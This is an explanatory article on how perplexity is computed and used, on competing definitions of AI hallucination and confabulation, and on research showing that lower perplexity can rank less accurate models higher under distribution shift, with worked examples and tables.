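# Evaluating factuality and hallucination under distribution shift: why perplexity fails and what replaces it

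## Perplexity, distribution shift and the two jobs perplexity is given

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The higher the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, the lower its perplexity. Researchers use perplexity to rank models and to judge whether to trust a particular output.

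Both uses of perplexity bear on factuality, the agreement of an answer with facts about the world, and on hallucination, which is roughly plausible content that is false or unsupported. But neither calculation involves checking facts. Perplexity is related to truth only to the extent that true statements are also predictable, and that relationship can fail when a model receives inputs unlike its training data.

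### From scores to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, known as logits, can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

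Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the network scores "all" at 1.2, "the" at 0.9, "your" at 0.1 and "that" at −0.5. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. To measure perplexity, it picks nothing. It moves through a text that already exists, reads off the probability of the token that actually follows, and carries on with that token in place, whatever the model favoured. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text:

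$$P(w_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

The symbol $w_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before token $i$. Because every factor is at most one, the product tends to shrink as the text grows, and a long text looks improbable merely for being long. Averaging over tokens removes that effect. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

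$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{\mathcal{L}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})}\right)^{1/n}$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the negative natural logarithms are about 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693. Their mean, the log-perplexity, is about 0.341, so the perplexity is $e^{0.341}$, or about 1.41. The right-hand formula gives the same result, since the product of the three probabilities is 0.36, its inverse is about 2.78, and the cube root of 2.78 is about 1.41.

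Developers usually report log-perplexity, often calling it "cross-entropy loss" or "pretraining loss". Models are trained to reduce it during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes it as a metric of next-token prediction, not of success at tasks.

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. People therefore sometimes read perplexity as the effective number of options at each step, though Raschka advises treating this only as an intuition, since the real spread varies widely between positions. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence of twenty tokens states the year of a treaty, and the model gave a probability of 0.1 to the year and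 0.99 to each of the other nineteen tokens. The perplexity is about 1.13, which is lower than in the three-token example.

### Ranking models and judging outputs

To rank models, a researcher computes each model's perplexity on a reference text that none of them saw in training. The model with the lowest perplexity ranks first. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Model A gives each word a probability of one third. Model B gives 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others. On the text "red red red red blue", A has a perplexity of 3 and B has a perplexity of 1.89, so B ranks first.

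The practice is older than today's chatbots and has recently moved into policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argued for perplexity as a metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards, and included OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with figures from Anthropic, a rival developer. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems and to be an honest assistant. This is a large omission for factuality, because people put their questions to the finished assistant and pretraining loss measures the model before reinforcement learning.

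*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary published on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, raises the same objection and adds that scores vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same sentence a total probability of 0.36. If one tokenizer cuts the sentence into three tokens, the perplexity is 1.41. If the other cuts it into six, the perplexity is 1.19. The second model gets a lower perplexity, which counts as a better score, even though both models predicted the sentence equally well. Raschka suggests bits per byte as a more comparable unit. It is calculated by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the total probability, here about 1.47 bits, and dividing by the length of the raw text in bytes, which is the same for both models.

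A fair ranking also requires that the models see the same amount of preceding text and that the reference text stay out of the training data, since training on it makes perplexity artificially low. Jurafsky and Martin note that even then, lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a task but does not guarantee it.

Judging a single output uses the same formula on a different kind of text, namely the words the model itself has just produced. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write it for a model that receives an input $x$, such as a news article, and produces an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, such as a summary:

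$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The log-perplexity of an output given the input can serve as a confidence score, which is any number used to predict whether a particular output is correct. A low value serves as a sign that the output is good, and a high value as a warning. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities while writing.

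Perplexity can separate right answers from wrong ones, but its formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose a user asks who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. One model answers "Charles Darwin" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, for a perplexity of 1.06. Another answers "Alfred Wallace" with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.67. A user who rejects any answer above 1.5 would keep the right one and reject the wrong one. But a model trained on many pages that repeat the same mistake could give that mistake a probability of 0.99.

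The two jobs differ in who supplies the text. For a ranking, a person chose it without any influence from the model's preferences. When the model supplies the text, the procedure for picking tokens already favours probable ones, so a low perplexity is partly built in. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature below 1 shifts more probability onto the leading candidates. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. A confidence score computed from the adjusted probabilities would rise too, even though the network and its input are the same. This is a good reason to compute perplexity from the original probabilities.

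### Distribution shift

Tests in machine learning commonly assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, but users' inputs often do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or tune a model and the inputs it now receives. In the three-word language, such a shift can reverse a ranking. Model B gives red a probability of 0.8, so it does well when most words are red. If the text becomes "blue blue blue blue red", B's perplexity rises from 1.89 to about 6.6 while A's stays at 3, so A now ranks above B even though neither model has changed. For real language, Jurafsky and Martin compare simple models of Shakespeare with simple models of the *Wall Street Journal*. Both produce something like English, but training on one source is close to useless for predicting the other.

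An input from a source unlike the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), and it can be near or far OOD depending on how much the source differs. For a summarizer tuned on BBC news articles, a CNN article is near OOD because the publisher and house style differ but the kind of text is the same. A transcript of friends chatting is far OOD. Ren and colleagues distinguish near from far by the nature of the documents, and support the distinction by counting how many short word sequences the sources share.

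For a summarizer like that, "the training distribution" refers specifically to the BBC articles used for tuning, and anyone who has those articles can compare a new one with them. The phrase is a little artificial even here, because the summarizer started as a model trained on a much broader body of text, which may have included plenty of text resembling a CNN article. But the tuning set still gives researchers a fixed reference for comparison.

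A general-purpose chatbot has no such point. Its pretraining data is mostly text scraped from the web, along with books, code and academic papers. Jurafsky and Martin describe one open collection of this kind, Dolma, which holds three trillion tokens. They say another, the 156-billion-token C4, "seems to consist in large part" of patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Developers then filter the text, train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and train it again on human preferences between answers, so it isn't obvious which of these datasets should count as the distribution. Because the data includes nearly every genre, a question about a village council in Bolivia is not far OOD as a piece of language, but the answer may appear on only one page or on none.

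A test published on the web may also be in the training data, in which case the model has been trained on questions that were meant to be new. An outsider cannot rule this out without the exact training data, which developers of open models can publish. For web-trained models, shift is therefore better described by specific properties, such as how rare a fact is or whether it is more recent than the training data, than by a single boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

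### Abstention, calibration and two measures of ranking

Abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions, abstains on 30 and answers the other 70, getting 63 right and 7 wrong. If it instead guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right, it has 69 correct answers and 31 errors. Guessing gives the model a higher simple accuracy, but somebody relying on its answers for a medical dose would prefer that it abstain.

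Calibration is how closely stated or implied probabilities match how often the corresponding statements are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for other percentages. If a language model attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers and only half are correct, it is overconfident. Perplexity is not a probability, so it must be converted into a chance of being correct before calibration can be assessed. A conversion fitted to one kind of input may be wrong for another.

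A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A useful forecast must also distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The standard measure of this ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

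Suppose we use perplexity to flag wrong answers, so wrong answers are the positive cases. Two wrong answers have perplexities of 1.9 and 1.4, and three right ones have 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6. The wrong answer has the higher perplexity in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so perplexity and log-perplexity always have the same AUROC. What it measures depends on which cases are positive. Ren and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive when they test for unfamiliar material. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers are separate tasks, since a model can summarize an unfamiliar article well and a familiar one badly.

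For ranking whole models, the corresponding tool is rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orderings, through values near 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exact reversal. Spearman's version, for $n$ items without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by perplexity, lowest first, and the same models rank 1, 2, 4, 3 by accuracy on factual questions, highest first. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs instead: five of the six pairs of models stand in the same order on both lists and one does not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The sign needs care when reading published figures. Low perplexity is good and high accuracy is good, so a researcher who correlates the raw numbers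 without reversing one of them will get a negative result exactly when perplexity is ranking the models well.

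## What counts as a hallucination

The AUROC of a hallucination detector depends on which outputs are labelled as hallucinations. The rough definition used so far, "plausible content that is false or unsupported", doesn't settle many of those labels, because a statement can be true but unsupported, or false but well supported. Researchers have compared outputs with the source text, the world, the training data and the model's other answers to the same question, and a sentence can pass some of these comparisons and fail others.

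### The source text and the world

The term "hallucination" spread first in tasks such as summarization and translation, where the model works from a text that anyone can consult. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and divides it into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. For example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's example, the article mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the summary adds that China has started such trials.

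Both types are failures of faithfulness, the agreement of an answer with the text the model received, so an annotator can find them using only the source and the output. A true statement can be a hallucination of either type. Ji and colleagues point out that an extrinsic hallucination may be correct and may even make a summary more informative. They also count a real person's phone number that a model reproduces from its training data as a hallucination, because the number does not appear in the source.

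Chatbots often answer without any source text, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps faithfulness as one main category and adds another, factuality hallucination. This covers claims that contradict known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, and claims that nobody can verify, such as saying that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The survey's faithfulness category is broader than the older one because it includes departures from the user's instructions and contradictions within the answer.

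This scheme counts more kinds of failure, but it groups very different ones under the same name. In one example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. The reply is true but still counts as a faithfulness hallucination, as does an algebra error that goes from 2*x* = 8 to *x* = 3. A developer could not tell from a single rate over all of these whether the model lacks facts, misreads instructions or reasons badly.

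Some later lists also have overlapping categories. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) lists intrinsic, extrinsic, factual and logical hallucinations. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination, an output that gives Einstein's birthplace as Berlin when the input gave Ulm, is also a factual error.

### The training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025), a set of hallucination tests, redefines "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". An intrinsic hallucination is now any statement that contradicts the input or isn't supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement inconsistent with the training data. The unsupported sentence about China's vaccine trials, which the 2022 survey classed as extrinsic, is intrinsic under these definitions.

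Bang and colleagues distinguish factual errors from hallucinations. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. But the answer agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be an extrinsic hallucination, because it disagrees with the training data. If the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document even though it is true.

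They separate hallucination from factuality because the remedies differ. Abstaining keeps a model from hallucinating but leaves it no better informed, while giving it current documents can correct an outdated answer. They also argue that factuality must be judged against an outside authority, which can be controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against the training data, a reference internal to the model.

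Few outsiders can consult that reference, though. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should have learned, and nonexistent entities for what it cannot have learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reuses the short-answer task, which in practice is close to an ordinary factuality test because a grader compares each response with a reference answer from a Wikipedia page.

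Training data also contain contradictions and mistakes. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if some part of the data supports it, so their definition excludes popular misconceptions. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, list the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as a hallucination that comes from repeated errors in the data.

### Two opposite meanings of confabulation

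*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned a misconception from its training data.

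Under this definition, a researcher can measure part of the problem without a reference answer by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. Deciding whether an answer is wrong still requires a reference answer. When Farquhar and colleagues evaluated their detector, they counted every incorrect answer as a positive case, including the consistent errors that their definition excludes.

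*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives "confabulation" nearly the opposite of its meaning in the 2024 paper, which Yarin Gal also co-wrote. It reserves "hallucination" for confident incorrect answers, and classifies them by rephrasing the question, varying the instructions and changing the sampling settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from an experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing that it was Noah. If every variant produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. The sotorasib answers, which the 2024 paper calls confabulations, are semantic illusions under this definition. A figure for confabulations may therefore count either the wrong answers that change or those that persist, depending on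 the definition used.

If no variant is correct and at least one contains a hedge or a refusal, Kim and colleagues label the case expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. They applied the labels to errors that two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, made on factual questions. When the prompt only asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the confabulations thus became expressed uncertainty once the prompt invited it, while semantic illusions barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

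### Van Deemter's critique

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), van Deemter argues that researchers "do not quite know" what they are assessing, even when a program turns a database record into a sentence. Using a record for a low-priced Italian restaurant as an example, van Deemter shows that published schemes classify the same faulty sentences differently, and that each scheme groups together errors that would mislead a customer in different ways.

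The proposed fix is to define the categories by which statements imply which others. A ⊨ B ("A implies B") means that B must be true whenever A is. The table compares the resulting categories with the intrinsic–extrinsic scheme and with a 2020 scheme by Dušek and Kasner, which separates hallucination from omission.

| Output | record ⊨ output | output ⊨ record | van Deemter | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
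|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an affordable Italian restaurant" | yes | yes | well matched | no error | no error |
| "an Italian restaurant" | yes | no | too weak | omission | no label |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | no | yes | too strong | hallucination | extrinsic |
| "a veggie restaurant" | no | no | independent | both | extrinsic |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | no | no | contradictory | both | intrinsic |

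Logic alone does not settle every case. It is unclear whether a thermometer reading above 22 °C entails that the day is warm. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine", read literally, mentions walls that are not in the weather data. Van Deemter leaves open whether a statement is a hallucination when the record makes it very probable but does not entail it.

A literally true sentence can also mislead. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a basketball report that names the leading scorer for the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because most readers will form a false belief. He also objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting is far more serious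 than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was, so a system that hallucinates more can still be better if fewer of its hallucinations are harmful.

A deeper problem is that this analysis needs an input for the output to express, and an open-ended question to a chatbot provides none. The evaluator must then judge whether the output is objectively true, and van Deemter doubts that this is always possible, for instance with a political essay. Treating the training data as the input would make every output count as supported, because the data contradict themselves and everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Bang and colleagues avoid this by requiring support from only some part of the data, so their definition does not count misconceptions found in the data as hallucinations.

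Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, decline to draw the line. They take the set of plausible texts, $\mathcal{X}$, and assume that it divides into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The error rate of a model $\hat{p}$ is the total probability it gives to the errors:

$$\mathrm{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}} \hat{p}(x)$$

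Their theorems on why pretrained models make errors hold wherever the line between valid outputs and errors is drawn, provided that the training text contains only valid examples. They compare this with the theory of classifying photographs as dogs or cats, which does not have to settle how to label a photograph of both.

This is enough to answer van Deemter in a theorem but not in a test, where someone still has to mark each answer. In their experiment, Kalai and colleagues sort answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave hedged answers to future work. Their division also applies to single texts, whereas whether an answer is arbitrary depends on what else the model would have said, so neither meaning of confabulation fits this division.

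### Attempts at a single definition

Some proposals rely on probability. Anh-Hoang and colleagues write that hallucination occurs when a model gives a hallucinated output a higher probability than a grounded one:

$$P(y_{\text{hallucinated}} \mid x) > P(y_{\text{grounded}} \mid x)$$

This describes how a hallucination might arise, but it can't serve as a definition, because applying it requires already knowing which output is hallucinated. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, also offers a probabilistic definition, with a threshold for detection.

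The most developed attempt at a single definition is *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asking where he lives. A model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

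Their solution is to make an evaluator specify three things:

- a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true (a document, a database or a chess position, for example);
- a view $V$, the part of that world that the model can see;
- a conflict policy $P$, which decides which source wins when sources disagree.

The evaluator then splits an output $y$ into its claims $C(y)$, and a function $T_{W,P}$ marks each claim true, false or unknown for the input $x$. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

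$$\exists\, c \in C(y): \; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

The two researchers can now see that they disagree about $W$ and $P$, not about the model. In a closed world such as chess, a program can compute every label exactly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not specify which world to use for open questions. They recommend a bounded and dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that splitting an output into claims and ranking the sources still require judgement.

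Their definition does not quite cover the earlier ones, although they say it does. It counts only false claims, while an extrinsic hallucination in the 2022 sense is a claim that the source leaves unknown. To count such a claim as a hallucination, an evaluator has to add a rule that the source is complete, so that whatever it omits is false.

The field shows little sign of having converged on a definition. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

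### Five hard cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on cases like these:

- **True addition.** A summary includes a true statement that the source lacks.
- **Outdated fact.** The model names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, which was right when its training data ended.
- **Lucky guess.** With no information about a person's birthday, the model picks a date and happens to be right.
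- **Hedged falsehood.** The model says "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1962", and it was 1965.
- **Invented source.** The model gives a correct answer and cites an article that does not exist.

Many of the entries below are inferred from the wording of a definition, because few authors discuss all five.

| Definition | True addition | Outdated fact | Lucky guess | Hedged falsehood | Invented source |
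|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | Only if world knowledge serves as the source | No, if world knowledge serves as the source | Yes, if the source contradicts it or lacks it | Yes, extrinsic, if the source lacks it |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, factuality | No | Yes, factuality | Yes, factuality |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes, intrinsic | No, a factual error | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, unless the training data support it | Yes, extrinsic |
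| Farquhar and colleagues | No | No, if the model repeats it consistently | No, arbitrary but not wrong | Yes, if it changes between samples | Yes, if the citation changes between samples |
| Kim and colleagues | No, if the test grades truth | Yes | No | No, unless some variant is correct | No, if the test grades only the answer |
| Liu and colleagues | No, unless the source counts as complete | Depends on the date of the reference world | No | Out of scope, unless it states a probability | Yes |

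Some test sets count a true statement as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it. RAGTruth, one of the sets that Agnimo and colleagues use, contains responses in which people marked every passage that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. A detector that looks only for falsehoods will miss some of these passages, and those misses will count as errors. This seems right for a summary of a patient's record, since a doctor would want to know about any addition, true or not.

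Two recent definitions conflict on whether an outdated fact counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues use it as an example of what is not a hallucination, while Kim and colleagues give missing current information as a typical cause of confabulation.

The lucky guess is a hallucination only under the training-data definition, and even then a test cannot detect it, because the answer matches the reference. Luck can also cause a confabulation to be mislabelled as a semantic illusion. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and each variant of the question has an independent 10% chance of getting the right answer. With ten variants, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. One correct answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion", which is meant to show that the model knows the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their rephrasings gave away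 almost no information about the answer, but that check does not rule out luck.

The formal rule also handles hedging poorly. If the model answers at least one variant of a question correctly, the rule counts any wrong answer as a semantic illusion, even if the original answer was "I don't know". It therefore classes some openly uncertain answers as hallucinations, even though hallucinations are supposed to be confident. It can also excuse a confident falsehood because the model hedged on a different wording of the question.

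Whether the invented source lowers the score depends on how much of the output the grader examines. A test that compares only the final answer with a reference gives the response full marks. Liu and colleagues would have the grader check every claim, including the false implied claim that the article exists.

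## Why lower perplexity does not pick the more accurate model

Perplexity is easier to measure than hallucination because it requires only a text, while counting hallucinations, however they are defined, requires a reference and someone to apply it. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity on a shared text can select the less accurate one. This can happen because perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right, and because averaging over a long text can hide a decisive mistake.

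### Accuracy and confidence

Take a test made of yes-or-no questions. A model gets a share $a$ of them right, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability, $1-\gamma$, which leaves $\gamma$ for the other answer. Only the probability of the true answer enters the perplexity. If the model chose correctly, that probability is $1-\gamma$ and the question costs $-\log(1-\gamma)$. If it chose wrongly, the true answer had only $\gamma$, and the question costs $-\log\gamma$. Weighting each cost by how often it occurs gives the log-perplexity:

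$$\mathcal{L} = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

A model that is 80% accurate at a confidence of 0.80 has an average log loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 0.50. A model that is 85% accurate at a confidence of 0.99 has an average log loss of 0.85 × 0.010 + 0.15 × 4.605, or about 0.70. Lower is better, so the less accurate model ranks higher. Almost all of the 0.70 comes from wrong answers, each of which adds nearly three times as much loss for the more confident model as for the other.

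| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

How accurate would the model with 0.99 confidence have to be to draw level? Setting the two log-perplexities equal and solving for the new accuracy $a'$ gives

$$a' = \frac{\mathcal{L} + \log\gamma'}{\log\gamma' - \log(1-\gamma')}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the old model's log-perplexity and $1-\gamma'$ is the new model's confidence. Here $a'$ is about 89.3%, so even a model that is 89% accurate would lose to one that is 80% accurate. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a single wrong answer that left the truth with no probability at all makes the perplexity infinite.

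Too little confidence also distorts the ranking. The most accurate model in the table, at 90%, comes third because it gives its answers a probability of only 0.60. Veličković and colleagues point out that an underconfident model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy falls.

The two versions of the 85% model in the table could be the same network. For any given accuracy, log-perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which in this simple test means the model is calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 2.65 lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85, which moves it from last place to first without changing any answers. Perplexity would rank the candidates by accuracy if all of them were calibrated and right more than half the time, but the ranking goes wrong when some are miscalibrated.

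### The parity experiment

Real models don't have one fixed level of confidence, so we can't use the formula to work out how often the ranking fails in practice. To find out, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the network design behind most language models, on a task called parity. Given a string of bits, the model has to answer 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the answer is 1 for 11010 and 0 for 01010.

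The rule is simple to state but hard for Transformers to extend to longer strings, which makes length a clean form of distribution shift. The researchers trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits, then tested it on new strings from that range and on strings of 128 bits. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps of a 5,000-step training run and compared the copies as if choosing among them. For each copy, they computed log-perplexity and micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label.

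On the familiar lengths, the Pearson correlation between log-perplexity and F1 was −0.94, so accuracy rose almost linearly as log-perplexity fell. At 128 bits the correlation was +0.31, so copies with lower perplexity tended, if anything, to be less accurate. The most accurate copy at 128 bits had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident, like the 85% model with 0.99 confidence in the table.

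The +0.31 correlation is weak evidence that perplexity is actively misleading on unfamiliar inputs, because it comes from about fifty copies of one small model on an artificial task, and neighbouring copies from one training run resemble each other. The loss of the strong correlation is more worrying. A developer who had seen only the results for short strings would have had good reason to choose by perplexity, and could not have known from those results that the method stops working at 128 bits.

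### One wrong bit in a long string

A model reading a contract or a long report predicts thousands of tokens, and perplexity averages over all of them. Veličković and colleagues prove that this average can approach its best possible value on a text the model gets wrong. Their proof uses a task in which the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to copy the string.

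The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, which reads from left to right as chatbots do, with compact position embeddings. Position embeddings are the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, and "compact" roughly means that they stay within fixed bounds. Most common schemes meet this condition. The proof also assumes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Suppose that the model correctly copies a string $\alpha$ however long it grows, for instance a run of zeros. Flip a single bit of $\alpha$ and call the new string $\beta$. The argument then goes like this:

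1. Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025 that a Transformer of this kind is continuous in a particular sense. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of positions, the model's predictions for them are almost identical.
2. Flipping one bit out of $N$ changes at most a share $1/N$ of the input. For a long enough string, this is small enough for the theorem to apply.
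3. When copying $\alpha$, the model gives each correct bit a probability clearly above one half. When copying $\beta$, it therefore still gives the bits of $\alpha$ more than one half.
4. Greedy decoding picks those bits, so the model writes out $\alpha$ when it should have written $\beta$.

The copy is wrong at the flipped bit and right everywhere else. If the model gives the other bits a probability of about $1-\gamma$, and the flipped bit costs $C$, then

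$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) \approx \frac{N-1}{N}\bigl(-\log(1-\gamma)\bigr) + \frac{C}{N}$$

The proof assumes that the software prevents probabilities from rounding to zero, so $C$ has an upper limit. As $N$ grows, $C/N$ tends to zero and the log-perplexity of the failed copy approaches that of the successful one. If the model assigns $\alpha$ a probability close to 1, both log-perplexities tend to zero.

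Suppose the model gives probability 0.999 to every correct bit and 0.001 to the flipped bit. The log-perplexity of the failed copy is about 0.070 with 100 bits, 0.0079 with 1,000 bits, and 0.0017 with 10,000 bits. A perfect copy scores 0.0010.

At each step, the researchers condition on the bits the model has already produced, whereas a standard perplexity measurement conditions on the true text. This makes no difference in their experiments because the flipped bit comes last. They used a string of zeros for $\alpha$ and the same string ending in a 1 for $\beta$, and tested a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits as well as Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. As the strings grew longer, to about 1,000 bits in Gemma's case, the predictions for the two strings converged and the probability of the final 1 fell sharply. The two log-perplexities also converged, as the proof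 implies. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, so the support comes from the overall trend rather than from each point.

The argument also holds for random sampling if the model is confident enough to generate all of $\alpha$ without a random error. During training, the flipped bit contributes only one part in $N$ to the loss, so the signal for copying $\beta$ weakens as the string gets longer.

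This result is a limited criticism of perplexity. Average accuracy per token would hide the failure just as well, since a copy of 10,000 bits with one error is 99.99% correct. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing in the proof depends on the logarithm. The theorem guarantees only that such a string exists and doesn't establish how often a user would supply one. The result matters most for texts in which one token, such as a dosage or the word "not" in a contract, decides whether the whole is right.

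### Counting only the tokens that matter

Researchers had already found this problem in long documents. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed that perplexity stays low or falls as inputs get longer, and argued that it may reflect only how well a model uses nearby words. Most words in a report are predictable from the sentence they are in. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts strongly predicts performance on short tasks, but several groups found no such link between perplexity on long texts and comprehension of them.

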